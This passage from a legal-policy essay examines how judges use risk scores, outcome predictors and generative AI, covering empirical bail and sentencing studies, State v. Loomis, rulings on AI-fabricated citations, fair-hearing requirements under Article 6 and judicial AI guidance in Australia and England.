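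Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the scores did not separate people well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail had little effect on how people behaved. By their estimate, only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and the rest would behave the same way on either.

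The second explanation points to a general limit of risk scores. A score estimates what someone will do if released, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that behaviour. Imai and colleagues distinguish a defendant who will reoffend only if released without bail from one who will reoffend with or without it. Both may have the same high score, but bail prevents an offence only in the first case. So even a judge who used an accurate score sensibly might not reduce crime.

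For Utah, they also show that whether the tool is worth using depends on one's values. Judges who saw its recommendations imposed unnecessary cash bail less often, so the more harm one thinks such bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the recommendations.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the tool in Wisconsin would have led to unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge's own decisions did. The judge therefore spared many people bail they didn't need by departing from the tool's advice, although seeing the printout did not make him any better at choosing when to depart from it.

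### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has used a risk tool in sentencing since 2003, which makes it a better place to look for change over time. The tool identifies low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison, such as probation. Judges do not have to follow its advice, and *Judging Risk*, an article on how Virginia's judges use the tool, reports that American states have generally made such tools advisory.

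The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia's judges often departed from the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool suggested, while Black offenders tended to receive longer ones. Some departures may be legally justified. Youth, for instance, can raise a risk score but still count in an offender's favour, because a sentence also reflects blame. Race cannot justify a departure, but the judges may also have known facts about the cases that were missing from the data.

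The tool's influence weakened over time. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed its advice on alternatives to prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

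A later study found more favourable results. Yi-Jen Ho and his co-researchers examined more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a recommendation for an alternative punishment increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by almost a month on average.

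When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration and the judge agreed, about 14% of offenders reoffended. When the judge chose incarceration instead, almost 26% did. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending, but the comparison alone can't show that it reduces reoffending, because judges did not choose at random whom to incarcerate. They may have noticed something that made certain offenders more dangerous than their scores implied, in which case the higher figure would reflect good judgment. Incarceration may also have made people more likely to reoffend, for example because they lost their jobs. Only the second explanation would mean that following the tool prevents crime.

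Ho also found that judges generally treated Black and white offenders with similar scores about equally, but rejected the tool's recommendations of an alternative more often for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The gap between men and women narrowed, however.

He suggests that judges should reconsider whenever they depart from the tool's advice. Doing so might catch some biased departures, but not the mistakes judges make by agreeing with the tool. A court could instead examine the pattern of departures across many cases. In Virginia, researchers could see the racial gap because they had the recommendations as a fixed point of comparison.

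### When a departure improves the decision

Overriding a tool's recommendation helps only if the judge knows something useful that the tool doesn't take into account. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this on 62 bail judges, using the random assignment of cases to compare their decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and others did worse.

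To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether there were aggravating circumstances. These details helped predict the better judges' decisions, which suggests that those judges were using them. The better judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges involving an adult victim or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct particularly well.

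The sample is small, so these profiles are only suggestive, but they fit the reference-class argument with one qualification. A judge has more information about the case than the tool uses, but it improves his decision only if he relies on the relevant parts. The judge in the roof case might depart from the 80% figure for a good reason, such as the expert's report, or for a bad one, such as the homeowner seeming pleasant.

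Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in a system where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too harsh with low-risk people whose current charge was serious. In simulations, an algorithm that predicted defendants' behaviour could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%.

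Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an outcome predictor, a model that predicts the judges' decisions. In simulations, it reduced crime more than the judges did. This is probably the best evidence that a model of judges can filter out some of their lapses, but it does not transfer easily to the roof case. The researchers had a measure of success that did not depend on what judges thought, mainly whether people came to court, so they could show that the model did better.

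### Using a score to explain a decision

Interviews reveal more about why judges consult a score than statistics on departures do. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and describes their use of scores as strategic. Judges make consequential decisions under competing pressures, and a score may lend those decisions legitimacy. But relying on scores can also undermine that legitimacy, because the tools contain measurement errors.

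Judges could use scores strategically in different ways. A judge with a long list of minor cases might simply follow the score in each one. A judge who expects criticism for releasing someone might cite a low score to defend a decision he would have made anyway. Only the first judge's decisions depend on the score, but the two uses would look the same in a table of agreement rates.

### The French trial of compensation software

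In spring 2017, several judges at the French appeal courts of Rennes and Douai spent a few months trying a company's software for calculating how much compensation a court awards. The trial was a rare field test of something closer to an outcome predictor.

According to the French Sénat's *Experimentation de la justice predictive* (2022), participants in the experiment recognised that the approach was modern, but the software needed substantial improvement. In its existing state, it offered judges nothing beyond the good case-law research tools they already had.

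Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), sociologists who studied the trial, note that the press called it a failure and a disappointment after the talk of "predictive justice". In their view, the phrase had spread much faster than the practice. For French judges, predictive justice had so far meant only experiments with software that processes large collections of past decisions.

The judges who took part in the trial wanted to try the software, but they objected that another figure adds little when a judge can already look up comparable awards and read the reasons for them. The trial therefore doesn't show that judges resist predictions in general. The published assessment is an overall opinion and doesn't report how often the software changed an award or how accurate its figures were. The software also dates from 2017, so the result is weak evidence about current language models.

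### Too little influence or too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges do not seem to rely on them too heavily. They think the fading influence of the scores in Virginia should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. Laboratory results are similar. In an experiment on bail decisions, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

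Others see the same pattern as a missed opportunity. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* says that judges often ignore pretrial recommendations, so the tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention. *Ghosting the Machine*, a 2023 paper on a tool that predicts reoffending, refers to judges' resistance in its subtitle.

Some of the effects may be larger than "modest" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. For a court that jailed 40% of defendants, that ratio would lower the figure to about 30%, a large change for the people concerned. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and better-designed studies have generally found smaller effects. Even so, the six-point shift in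 Utah would matter to many people in a busy court system.

The evidence counts strongly against wholesale deference, at least to these tools. A judge who had stopped thinking for himself would not depart from a quarter of the recommendations, as the Wisconsin judge did, or from half, as happened in Utah. But a judge who usually thinks for himself may still show automation bias by accepting an occasional bad recommendation.

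To detect whether a tool made a judge's decisions worse, researchers would need to identify cases in which the tool was wrong and the judge had enough information to know it, then compare his decisions in those cases with and without the tool. The Wisconsin researchers came closest when they looked separately at cases in which the tool recommended cash bail and those in which it didn't. They found no sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at overriding it correctly. That result is consistent with a mixture of helpful and harmful changes, but also with almost no effect. So there is good evidence that judges kept using their own judgment when given risk scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores never made their decisions worse.

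### What the studies could not detect

The design of the Wisconsin trial may have limited the tool's influence. According to Raji and Liu, only one judge took part, and he saw the assessment in only about half of his cases. They point out that people like to decide consistently. A judge who often has to decide without the assessment may pay little attention to it when he has it. He may also learn which kinds of defendant score badly and apply that knowledge when the assessment is missing, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike. Either effect would lead the trial to understate the influence of a tool that judges see every day. A better trial would vary the share of cases with an assessment from one judge to another, to test whether judges who see it more often respond to it more.

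Slow changes are even harder to detect. The Wisconsin court assigned cases for about 30 months, and during that time the judge kept making some decisions without the tool. He would lose that practice in a court that used the tool for every case. In Virginia, which has the longest record, judges came to rely on the tool less. But the same may not happen with a tool that judges find more useful, or with judges who started work after it arrived and have no earlier habits to return to. Studies that track a court's average from year to year could miss a difference between longer-serving and newer judges.

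These studies also don't measure whether a prediction changes how a judge reads a file. Utah's judges entered their decisions in an online system, and the researchers compared those decisions with the recommendations. In the roof case, the 80% prediction might leave the result unchanged but make the judge more sceptical of the homeowner's witnesses or less generous with damages. Counting how often he ruled for the predicted winner would miss both effects.

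The biggest gap in the evidence concerns tools that produce written reasons. The Public Safety Assessment's printout contains scores, a recommendation and a short list of facts about the defendant's age and record, but no argument. A judge who has just heard about the defendant's job and family can therefore see that the assessment leaves them out. A language model given the whole file can produce a recommendation that mentions the job and the family and includes reasons why they don't matter. That recommendation may be no better, but the judge would find it harder to spot what was missing.

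Ben-Michael and colleagues tested part of such a tool. They gave the language model Llama 3 the same facts about each defendant that the assessment uses, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice in detail. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. Current models are much stronger and might do better, especially with the whole file. But the judge never saw Llama 3's explanations, so the results can't show whether a detailed argument for cash bail would have persuaded him when a bare recommendation did not.

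## Reasons, disclosure and the parties' right to answer

A post-decision check seems to waste the judge's time if it never changes a result. But if it does change results, some people win or lose partly because of a prediction that neither side saw or had a chance to answer.

The first half of the dilemma is too harsh, though the second is harder to answer. A check can improve a judgment without changing who wins. In the roof case, the judge still decided for the homeowner but added a paragraph on late notice, so the builder now knows why that point failed.

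### A prompt is not a reason

The usual reply distinguishes what made the judge look again from his reason for deciding. If the 80% figure prompts him to reread the file and he finds that the homeowner reported the leak too late, the late notice is his reason for ruling for the builder. The figure only explains why he was rereading. Many things lead judges to reopen files, such as a colleague's doubts or a bad night's sleep, and no court lists them in its judgments. The parties need only a chance to answer the point about late notice.

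This works when the judge finds something definite, but less well when the evidence could support either result. Suppose the case depends on whether to believe the homeowner or the builder about a conversation on the scaffolding. The judge believed the homeowner, saw the 80% prediction, reread the transcript and now finds the builder slightly more convincing. He can write good reasons for that, but nobody, including him, can tell whether the transcript or the prediction changed his mind. Asking whether his reasons would stand without the prediction doesn't help, because equally good reasons supported the opposite result the day before.

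In such cases, a court could allow a judge to change the result after a check only if the judge can name a document, passage or legal rule that they had overlooked or misread. This rule would block some good changes of mind, since a second look at a witness's evidence is sometimes better than the first. But it would give the parties a specific reason to respond to.

The reply also looks weaker across many cases than in one. If the tool always predicts that the claim will fail, as in the earlier example, the judge rereads his drafts that favour homeowners and never those that favour builders. Each correction has a proper legal reason, but the court has still treated the two sides unequally. A homeowner could complain of this only if she knew how the court chooses which drafts to reread.

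### The clerk and the colleague

Defenders of such checks often compare the tool to a law clerk or a colleague, whose help courts already accept. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a ruling on an arbitrator's award, the Quebec Superior Court lists research assistants, clerks, translation help and conversations with colleagues as legitimate, provided that the decision-maker stays responsible for the drafting.

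A decision-maker can accept substantial help. In 1999 Dario Milo, then completing his legal training in South Africa, wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, following the arbitrator's views and directions. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's bill and asked the courts to review the award. As Milo (2026) recounts in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the Supreme Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrator because the parties had agreed that his assistant would do substantive work. The court said the question was ultimately "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

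Courts attach conditions to help that may lead a judge to reconsider a case. The Canadian authority on consulting colleagues is *Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990), in which a labour board discussed a panel's draft decision at a meeting of its full membership. Canada's Supreme Court allowed this because the meeting kept to law and policy and accepted the panel's findings of fact, the panel stayed free to decide, and the parties could expect a chance to answer any new ground. An outcome predictor that works from the evidence fails the first condition because its forecast covers the facts as well as the law. A tool that only listed legal points missing from the draft would come much closer to meeting it.

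A clerk, unlike a model, has promised confidentiality and can lose her job for breaking that promise. This difference matters less than hidden training data does, because the judge's own oath covers the decision whoever helped him with it. A judge who has worked with a clerk for a year may know that she overrates expert reports, and he can ask what she read before she wrote her memo. If she used to work for the builder, the homeowner can object. Neither the judge nor the homeowner can do anything comparable with a model whose developer keeps the training cases secret.

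The biggest difference between a clerk and a statistical tool is that every court may end up using the same tool. If a clerk misreads a standard notice clause, the mistake misleads one judge, and the appeal court, which has its own clerks, will probably notice. If a hundred judges use a tool that makes the same mistake, it can affect every homeowner with that clause, and it may survive appeal if the appeal judges use the tool too.

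The parties rarely see a clerk's memo, though, and someone could fairly conclude that courts should disclose more about clerks rather than less about machines.

### *State v. Loomis*

In the best-known American ruling on a judge's use of a computer-generated risk score, the defendant had seen the score. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge cited them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

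Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He claimed that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method a trade secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that it was improper to use his sex in calculating the score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three in 2016. On secrecy, it pointed out that Loomis could check his own questionnaire answers and that outside studies had tested the scores. He also had the same report as the judge, unlike the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), where the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on confidential information the defence never saw. On the second claim, the Wisconsin court held that a judge may consider a score alongside other evidence but may not use it to decide whether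 someone goes to prison or for how long. On the third, it accepted that men reoffend more often on average and that a score ignoring sex would therefore misjudge both men and women.

The court also told judges to name independent factors that support the sentence, and it required five written warnings in any report that includes the scores:

- The developer has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors.
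- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores overrate the risk of minority offenders.
- No study has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- The developers designed the tool for decisions by prison and probation officials, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the warning that the scores may overrate minority offenders has reason to doubt the score in front of him, but he can't act on that doubt because he doesn't learn whether the score is too high, or by how much. The warnings help the defendant even less. Loomis could have corrected a wrong date in his record, but he couldn't argue that the tool gave his age too much weight, because he didn't know what weight it gave. The judge didn't know either, which was enough to distinguish the case from *Gardner* but meant that nobody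 in the courtroom could challenge the method.

The distinction between considering a score and letting it determine the sentence is also hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but no one could test that. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a court may consider a score but may not rely on it, which comes close to allowing judges to look at a score only if it does not affect the sentence.

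Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, propose a better answer to the secrecy problem. They would bar companies from using trade-secret law to block access to a tool's algorithm and data. A court would instead issue a protective order letting the defence examine them but not share them. This should work well for a scoring formula. With a language model, the defence would learn very little from inspecting billions of numerical settings. Its expert would also need to run the model on altered versions of the case to see what changes the answer, and many defendants can't pay for an expert.

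*Loomis* gives little support for a check that the parties don't know about. If the judge in the roof case consults the predictor privately, the homeowner sees less than Loomis did, and her position is closer to the defendant's in *Gardner*. The judge has good reason not to rely on the prediction, because it isn't evidence about her roof, but that is a poor reason to keep it from her.

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, also uses *Loomis* to argue for a stricter limit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he holds that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to the case. Statistical outputs can't provide one, because a correlation is not a reason about this case. He would therefore allow tools only while reasoning written by a human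 remains the operative legal act. Under that test, a judge could not cite a score as his reason, but he could still follow the score and then write sound reasons of his own.

### When a machine may have written the reasons

In 2026 courts began to deal with a more extreme possibility, that software had supplied the reasons for a decision. In the Quebec case, the operator of a care home claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when, it said, it had kept beds ready but had not been paid. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The operator gave notice nearly three years after the health authority refused to pay, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

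The operator and its trade association then checked his footnotes. All the articles and cases he cited to support his own reasoning were fictitious, and several of the references led to unrelated decisions. On 22 April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

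The fault Sheehan found was procedural. Parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide, and writing the reasons is part of deciding. He quoted the Quebec Court of Appeal's remark that people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it, which an arbitrator does not do if a machine writes the justification. Sheehan did not find that the arbitrator had reached the wrong result. Quebec law barred him from reviewing the merits, and he noted that the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause in a construction dispute.

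This supports having a judge write his reasons before he sees any output. It also points to a gap in the court's inference. The fictitious authorities show that the arbitrator didn't verify the text, but he might have decided the case before asking for it. Sheehan thought the evidence was sufficient on the balance of probabilities, without an expert, because every authority behind the reasoning was false. He added that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

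In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg decided an urgent appeal on 31 July about whether two children should stay at their private school while their father pursued a further appeal. An acting judge had earlier ruled that they should. His judgment contained about a dozen errors, including misattributed quotations and a non-existent case that he cited in five paragraphs. Two of the appeal judges upheld his order and declined to discuss AI.

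Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought an AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, and he had not yet had a chance to explain. If she had concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Because she could not conclude that, her remark doesn't bind other courts. She decided the question again using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers.

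Opperman also distinguishes AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". A judge who writes his own draft, runs the predictor and signs because it agrees with him has decided the case himself but left the final verification to a machine. To keep the tool an assistant in her sense, he would have to be ready to sign before seeing the prediction, and not treat its agreement as a further reason to sign.

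The Supreme Court of India had been stricter earlier that month in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). It set aside a tribunal's ruling that relied on invented precedents, along with the appeal ruling that had upheld it. In a passage Opperman quotes, the court said that such a decision must be set aside even if the false material did not directly affect the result. The Quebec Superior Court would instead weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award.

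A strict rule suits invented precedents, because anyone can check whether a precedent exists. If courts extended the rule to predictions, they would have to set aside a judgment whenever the judge had glanced at a predicted percentage, and few judges would then admit to having done so. The Indian court confined the rule to fake material and said that it doesn't affect proper uses of AI.

Proof is the main obstacle in all such cases. The law firm Webber Wentzel concludes in *The right to a human judge* that South African litigants have that right but can hardly enforce it. Deliberation is confidential, and courts presume that judges honour their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. In Quebec and Johannesburg, the losing side had evidence only because it had checked the citations. Such a check would not reveal that a judge had deferred to a prediction if the cases cited were real.

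### A judge who said what he had done

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), taxpayers in a dispute worth about £15 million wanted the tax authority to hand over more documents. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge in the First-tier Tribunal, granted part of the request, then added a passage in which he volunteered that he had used AI to produce the decision.

He named the tool as the judiciary's secure version of Copilot. He had used it mainly to summarise documents, and not for legal research. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He considered the case suitable because he was deciding it on written submissions and did not have to assess any witness's honesty. Under the governing principle, which he took from a higher tribunal, a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge brought "their own independent judgment"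 to the issues.

As McNall pointed out, judges have no general duty to describe their preparatory work, so he told the parties more than he had to. But they couldn't check his account, because the decision doesn't include the summaries, the prompts or the version of the software. In the same decision, he told the tax authority that what it said about missing papers in a written submission was not evidence. A judge's assurance about his own checking deserves more trust than a litigant's excuse, but an appeal court can't test it any more easily.

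A fair reading of the decision is also a better safeguard against omissions in a summary than against the influence of a prediction. If Copilot had left out an important letter, the taxpayers could notice that the decision didn't deal with it. But a decision might deal with every letter and seem sound even if a prediction had swayed the judge against them.

Arbitration offers a more open arrangement. Milo describes a service that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy before it drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and finalise. The software has a larger role than McNall gave AI, and the parties have to agree to that role. But a court that used AI only for summaries could also let the parties check them.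 The taxpayers in McNall's case would have been well placed to spot a missing letter.

### What Article 6 requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when a court decides someone's civil rights or a criminal charge. The homeowner's claim falls within it. (Asylum claims and ordinary tax assessments don't, though national law often gives similar protection.)

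The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a fair hearing requires courts to give reasons, though not to answer every argument in detail. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant had argued that his landlord sued too late, and the Spanish appeal court ended the lease without mentioning the point. The European Court found a violation because nobody could tell whether the Spanish judges had rejected the argument or forgotten it. This duty concerns the reasons a court states, so a judgment for the builder that properly explained the late notice would satisfy it, whatever first drew the judge's attention to the notice.

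When the court assesses impartiality, it presumes that a judge has no personal bias until someone proves otherwise. It also applies an objective test, asking whether the arrangements would give an outside observer legitimate doubts. Seeing a prediction doesn't in itself make a judge partial, any more than knowing that most building claims fail does, but the tool's origin could raise doubts. If a company that insures builders had trained the predictor, the homeowner would have a respectable argument without having to prove that the tool's origin affected the result. A defendant could make the same argument about a tool that the prosecution service had built.

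The right to comment is the most demanding of the three requirements. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court sent the Swiss Federal Court its observations on an appeal, and the appellant never saw them. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation even though the observations contained no new facts or arguments. The parties must be able to see and discuss anything submitted to influence a court's decision, and they decide whether it needs an answer.

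The expert report in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997) was more like an outcome predictor. After a young woman died in hospital, a French court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed the staff without her parents present. The parents could criticise the finished report, but the Strasbourg court thought this came too late to be effective. The expert had addressed essentially the same question the judges had to decide, in a technical field they didn't know, so his report was likely to dominate their assessment. An outcome predictor also addresses the question before the court, using a method few judges understand.

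A court that wanted to keep its tool's output private would rely on *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), in which the Strasbourg court accepted that a reporting judge's draft decision need not go to the parties because it was an internal working document. That reasoning fits a consistency check, which works only on the judge's own text, but it fits a forecast less well because a forecast draws on thousands of past cases that neither side has cited. How the Strasbourg court would classify a prediction seems to be an open question. Until it decides, it is safer to tell the parties in advance that the judge may run the tool, and to put any new point to both sides before relying on it.

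### What a court would have to keep

A general notice wouldn't let anyone test what happened in a particular case, so the court needs a record made at the time. Villasenor and Foggo propose preserving a snapshot of the algorithm and the data it used whenever an AI algorithm produces a risk assessment. For a post-decision check, the record would need to hold at least the following.

| What the court keeps | What a party or appeal court could then test |
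|---|---|
| Tool, version and settings | Whether anyone had tested this version, and whether a second run gives a similar result |
| Input, including any instructions to the tool | Whether the expert's report was in it, and whether the draft judgment was kept out |
| Output, exactly as the judge saw it | Whether it included a point, a case or a warning label that the parties never had a chance to answer |
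| Times of the draft, the output and the final decision | Whether the judge really decided first |
| Any change in the result or the reasons, with its legal ground | Whether something in the file accounts for the change |

Suppose the homeowner loses and an appeal court opens the record. The input might show that the tool never received her expert's report, which would explain the 80%. The times might show that the judge saw the figure four minutes after opening the file, an hour before he recorded his provisional decision. Or the record might contain a dated draft in her favour and a change the next morning that cites the dehumidifier invoice. In that case, the check worked as intended, and her appeal should be about the invoice.

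Keeping a snapshot is hard when a company runs the model on its own computers and replaces it every few months. A court would have to secure continued access to old versions in its contract, or at least save the full output. Even the same version may produce a different output on a second run, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that someone had altered the record.

Villasenor and Foggo also want tools to be consistent, so that defendants with substantially identical profiles don't get materially different assessments at different times. To check this, the court would have to rerun a fixed set of old cases after every update to the tool and publish any differences in the assessments, because inconsistency can't be detected from a single record.

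If an appeal court finds that a judge made a change without recording the ground for it, and only a legal question is in dispute, the court can answer that question itself, as Opperman did. If the result depended on whom to believe, a new hearing before another judge seems the only fair remedy, because the appeal judges haven't heard the witnesses. Sheehan left open whether, on an ordinary appeal, a correct decision might stand despite such a breach.

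### Opening the judge's deliberations

One objection is that these records expose a judge's tentative views, which the law normally keeps private. Judges need to be able to try out a view and abandon it. A losing party who read that the judge had first written a judgment in her favour would feel robbed and would probably appeal, however good the reasons for the change. Judges might respond by refusing to change their minds after a check, which would defeat its purpose, or by asking a chatbot on a private phone, which leaves no court record.

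These drawbacks are serious, but they justify limiting access to the record rather than keeping none. Before the hearing, the court could tell both sides which tool and version it uses and give them the test results, since this information does not reveal the judge's thinking. The judgment could state that a check took place, while the input, output and first draft stayed under seal. If a result had changed without a recorded legal ground, the outside reader who reviews the logs would alert the parties, and an appeal court could then open the file.

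Canadian law already has a version of this compromise for administrative tribunals. In *Tremblay* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a tribunal's deliberations stay secret unless a litigant has valid reasons to believe that the tribunal broke the rules of fair procedure. Courts' deliberations have stronger protection, so the ruling doesn't apply to them directly.

Confidentiality also protects a machine's contribution less than it protects the judge's own thoughts. According to the Quebec ruling, arbitrators deliberate in secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion, and a decision-maker who enters a case into an AI tool may himself breach that secrecy. Since the rule is meant to prevent outside influence, it hardly justifies hiding a machine's influence on the decision.

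Official guidance differs on whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Webber Wentzel reports that English and New Zealand judges need not do so, while Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 give parties a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI helped produce. South Africa's unpublished draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made to a court document. Even that wording might not cover a prediction, because a percentage could change the judge's mind without adding any text to the judgment.

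## What courts and legislators allow

Disclosure becomes an issue only if the judge may consult a machine at all. Suppose the judge in the roof case has finished a draft ruling in the homeowner's favor and wants a machine to check it before he signs. He might ask it to find contradictions, or documents in the file that the draft ignores. He might ask a language model which side should win, or run an outcome predictor and compare its forecast with his result.

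Few official rules directly address a judge's use of a statistical prediction to check a finished draft. Most restrict something broader, such as using AI for "decision-making", and leave the judge to decide whether that includes such a check.

### Australia's ban and its exception

Australia's courts and tribunals each make their own rules on AI, but the chief justices also publish shared guidance on conduct. The Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand's *Guide to judicial conduct* (2026) states that judges "must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making". Justice Emilios Kyrou (2026), who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, quoted the rule in a June speech to a Canadian judicial seminar. He pointed out that the ban does not cover "supportive uses of AI" and that the guide does not define them.

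Finding two inconsistent dates in a draft seems like support for the judge's work. Asking which side should win seems like decision-making, even after the judge has written a draft, because he can still change the result until he signs it. Asking whether the reasoning is convincing could count as either.

Kyrou's own tribunal is much stricter. Its code for members who are not judges forbids them to use generative AI to get guidance on the outcome of a case or to write any part of their reasons. It also forbids "any form of feedback or assistance" on reasons they have already prepared, so a member can't run the check for contradictions that Birss runs on his finished judgments in England. Members also may not enter any tribunal information into a generative AI application, which by itself would rule out pasting in a draft. They may use generative AI for general research if they verify the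 results.

Kyrou defends the ban on using AI for decisions, arguing that a decision-maker who shared the decision with a machine would break the oath of office, that confidential material could leak, and that the output might be false. He also cites Robert French, a former chief justice, who fears that people will lose the skill of resolving disputes and asks whether relying on an opaque tool is any different from throwing dice.

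These reasons are strong grounds for not letting a model decide a case, but weaker grounds for forbidding it to check for contradictions. A secure system deals with most of the worry about leaks, and a member can see without help whether paragraphs 12 and 30 give different dates. The better argument for a broad ban is that people can follow it without deciding where proofreading ends. Kyrou warns that when Copilot proofreads a document, it may go beyond correcting typing errors and change the substance.

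Both the guide and the tribunal's code refer to generative AI. A statistical predictor that only outputs "claim fails, 80%" doesn't generate text, so on a literal reading neither rule covers it. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since Kyrou's reasons apply just as well to such a predictor, but a judge accused of misconduct could fairly cite the wording as a defence.

The Supreme Court of Victoria doesn't presently use AI for decisions or reasons. In a statement quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, the court explains that AI does not engage in reasoning or in "a process specific to the circumstance before the court". That explanation would apply to both kinds of tool, and the part about specific circumstances is close to Bex and Prakken's objection to applying a frequency to a single case. The statement describes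 the court's current practice and is not a permanent ban.

### Advice for English judges

The rules in England and Wales are looser. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a six-month-old version on 31 October. It accepts generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool" and describes chatbots as perhaps best for "obtaining non-definitive confirmation of something".

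In context, that phrase refers to information a judge would recognise as correct but doesn't have to hand, such as the name of a familiar case, though he could take it as an invitation to ask about his draft. The guidance lists legal analysis among the tasks it does not recommend, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Asking which side should win the roof case is legal analysis, so the guidance discourages it but doesn't forbid it.

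This objection is about quality, so it weakens as models improve, whereas Kyrou's argument from the oath would apply even to a perfect model. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers the judiciary's secure Copilot, which isn't a public chatbot, although the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page applies all of the guidance to Copilot.

The firmer duties help with the roof case. Judges must always read the underlying documents, keep private information out of public chatbots, and check the accuracy of anything an AI tool provides before relying on it. A judge can easily use the file to check a reported contradiction between two paragraphs, or a claim that the contract contains a notice clause, but he can't use it to check the 80% figure. Read literally, the guidance would let him look at the prediction but not rely on it, which is roughly what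 auxiliary use requires. It doesn't require him to record his own view first, and it doesn't mention outcome predictors.

One English judge has used Copilot openly after deciding a case. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice, describes a 2026 judgment about an injured child whose parents had learning difficulties. Judge Hesford published two simplified versions, one in plain prose and one with bullet points and emoji, with a note explaining that Copilot had produced both. The parents' lawyers could compare these versions with the full judgment, but they would have had no Copilot output to compare if the judge had used it privately to check a draft.

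### A finished draft under the EU's AI Act

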